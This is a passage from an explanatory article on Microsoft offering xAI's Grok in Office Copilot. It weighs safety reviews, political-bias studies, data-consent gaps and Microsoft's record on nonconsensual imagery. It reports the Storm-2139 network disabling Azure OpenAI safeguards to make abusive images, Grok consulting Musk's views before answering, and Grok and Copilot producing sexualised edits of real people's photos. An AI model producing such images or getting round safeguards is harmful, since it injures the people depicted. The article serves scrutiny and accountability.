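Microsoft says in its general documentation that it applies "security and safety evaluations" across the AI services built into its online products, and that subprocessors "may also have" their own. This leaves open whether SpaceXAI evaluated Grok itself, and without a model card customers can't easily tell what it tested.

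The best evidence that Microsoft's review has consequences is the delay to Grok 4 in 2025, which Warren reported. Microsoft held the model back even though it was keen to host Grok.

Customers also don't know whether Microsoft repeats the review for each new version. If Copilot moved from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 in the autumn, a test of the older model would be weak evidence about the newer one. This is a problem with GPT and Claude too, but OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish long safety reports that customers can read.

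Microsoft could easily give a better answer by naming the version it reviewed and publishing how often Grok produced harmful or invented text, with the same figures for GPT and Claude. Until it does, customers have to trust Microsoft's judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

### Does Grok slant what it writes?

Many people who dislike Musk's politics expect Grok to share them. Tests of earlier versions don't support that view in its simple form.

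In November 2025, Anthropic compared how six models handled 1,350 pairs of political requests. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as one essay in favour of a Democratic policy and another in favour of a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally good. The scores show how often a model treated both sides alike:

| Model | Even-handed answers |
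|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four models' scores are too close to rank with confidence. Anthropic competes with Musk's company and had no reason to flatter Grok, which makes the result more believable. But the test measures equal treatment, so a model that invented facts for both sides could still score well.

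In May 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall got a different result when they had more than 10,000 Americans judge models' answers to 30 political questions. People thought most of the models leaned left, and rated xAI's as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. These ratings reflect how answers look to readers, who may see a slant in a statement that is simply accurate.

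The New York Times found that Grok's answers could change quickly. It put 41 political questions to successive versions and reported in September 2025 that xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right by 11 July. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The updates included new instructions from xAI. Any slant caused by those instructions should disappear in Office, where Microsoft writes the instructions.

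Grok could still have a slant from its training. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had no opinion, so it looked for what the company or Musk might think. By that account, nobody had told it to. This behavior would probably have less effect in Office, where Grok doesn't appear to search X.

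All these results are for models from 2025. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 could be better or worse, and the tests covered political questions, not work in Word. Political slant hardly matters in a table of regional sales, but it matters far more if, say, a charity asks for a page of background on immigration. Every figure on that page could be correct, and the page could still mislead if Grok left out figures that supported a different conclusion. The charity could run the same request with Claude or GPT and look for facts that appear in only one version.

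Factual errors are probably a bigger risk than slant for most companies. According to Buckley, fact-checking experts have warned since early 2025 that Grok's public answers can sound confident when they are wrong. He blames part of the problem on X, where reliable reports appear next to rumours and satire. Copilot should avoid much of that problem, but a confident mistake is harder to notice in a polished report than in a post on X.

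### Can people refuse to have Grok handle their data?

Microsoft's defenders can say that nobody has to use Grok, since it is off until an administrator turns it on. This argument is strong when applied to organisations, but much weaker when applied to the people inside them and the people they write about.

An employee can choose GPT or Claude by name, but she can't stop a colleague from opening a shared document with Grok, even if the document is her performance review. If she leaves the menu on Auto, she may not know which company has processed her text.

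People named in a document have even less control. Suppose a woman whose photo Grok sexualised applies for a job in Texas. If the recruiter uses Grok to summarise the applications in Word, SpaceXAI will process her CV. She probably won't know, and she has no setting to change. She might object strongly to that company having her address and work history, even if it deletes them within seconds.

Microsoft could fairly answer that job applicants don't choose an employer's email provider or payroll company either. Its contract also limits what SpaceXAI may do with the data, which makes misuse of the CV unlikely. But that protection depends on SpaceXAI keeping to the contract. This applicant has good reason to distrust the company, and only the employer can decide not to use Grok.

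Excluding European customers does not protect everyone in Europe, because an American company could still use Grok on a document about someone in London or Berlin.

Employers can fix part of this themselves by keeping Grok away from personnel files, complaints and job applications, and by telling staff when it is switched on. Microsoft could help by letting the owner of a file block a particular supplier. A company that handles many complaints of harassment or abuse would be wise to leave Grok off altogether.

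### Does the decision fit Microsoft's own record?

Microsoft has taken a strong public position against nonconsensual sexual imagery. Its code of conduct for business AI services prohibits customers from using them to make nonconsensual intimate content. Adding Grok to Word doesn't break that code, which applies to what customers do with Microsoft's services and not to what a supplier allows on its own social network.

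Microsoft also has a code of conduct that requires suppliers to obey the law, including privacy law. The Canadian finding is directly relevant to that requirement, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have said whether it considered the finding before it made SpaceXAI a subprocessor.

Microsoft has worked with groups that help victims. In September 2024 it announced a partnership with StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL. Someone who fears that an intimate picture will spread can use StopNCII to make a digital fingerprint of it on her own device, without uploading the picture. Participating companies then look for matches on their services. Microsoft said it had already acted on 268,899 images in Bing's search results.

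Fingerprints work well against a picture that someone keeps reposting, but much less well against Grok's image editor, which could make a new picture from an ordinary photo in seconds. The victim can't fingerprint an image that doesn't exist yet, so the maker of the tool has to prevent it from being created.

Microsoft has accepted that responsibility for its own models. On 12 September 2024, the White House announced that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and two other AI companies had promised to test their models repeatedly to guard against producing sexual abuse images. xAI wasn't on the list. Two years later, Microsoft added Grok to a menu whose other outside suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had made that promise. The promise was voluntary, and those two companies may not have kept it perfectly, but Microsoft could reasonably have asked SpaceXAI to make it too.

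In December 2024, Microsoft also sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, disabled safeguards and sold access. The buyers then made harmful images, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

That case was largely about breaking into Microsoft's systems, so it doesn't oblige the company to reject a supplier with weak safeguards. But it makes the Grok deal look inconsistent. The Storm-2139 defendants allegedly needed stolen keys and special software to get such images out of Microsoft's service, while many X users could get them by replying to a photo and asking Grok.

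Microsoft's own image tools have failed too. In January 2024, sexualised AI images of Taylor Swift spread on X, and 404 Media traced them to a group that recommended Microsoft's Designer. Satya Nadella called the images "alarming and terrible", and Microsoft tightened the tool's safeguards.

A more recent report shows that the problem persists. On 28 September 2026, 16 days after the Grok preview opened, 404 Media used internal documents to describe how contractors review picture edits made by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) summarises the report. Reviewers see a user's request, the photo and two edits, and pick the better edit. One reviewer said that many requests were sexual and "dubiously consensual". Examples included shortening a woman's skirt and enlarging her breasts. *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report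 being flooded with explicit images* (Endicott, 2026) adds that reviewers said they had to assess upskirt photos without warning.

These accounts don't show how often Copilot carried out the sexual requests. The full headline of TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) refers to "sexualized AI edits", which suggests that Copilot carried out some. Bot Mutiny's listed criteria for choosing an edit include following the user's instructions and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, but not consent. Microsoft may check for consent at another stage. It told 404 Media that it uses customer data to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct.

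Microsoft's own image editor is a more direct risk to people in photographs than a text-only version of Grok. Stronger safeguards on the editor would probably prevent more abuse than removing Grok from Word. Copilot doesn't publish its edits under a stranger's photo, as Grok did on X, and nothing suggests abuse on the same scale.
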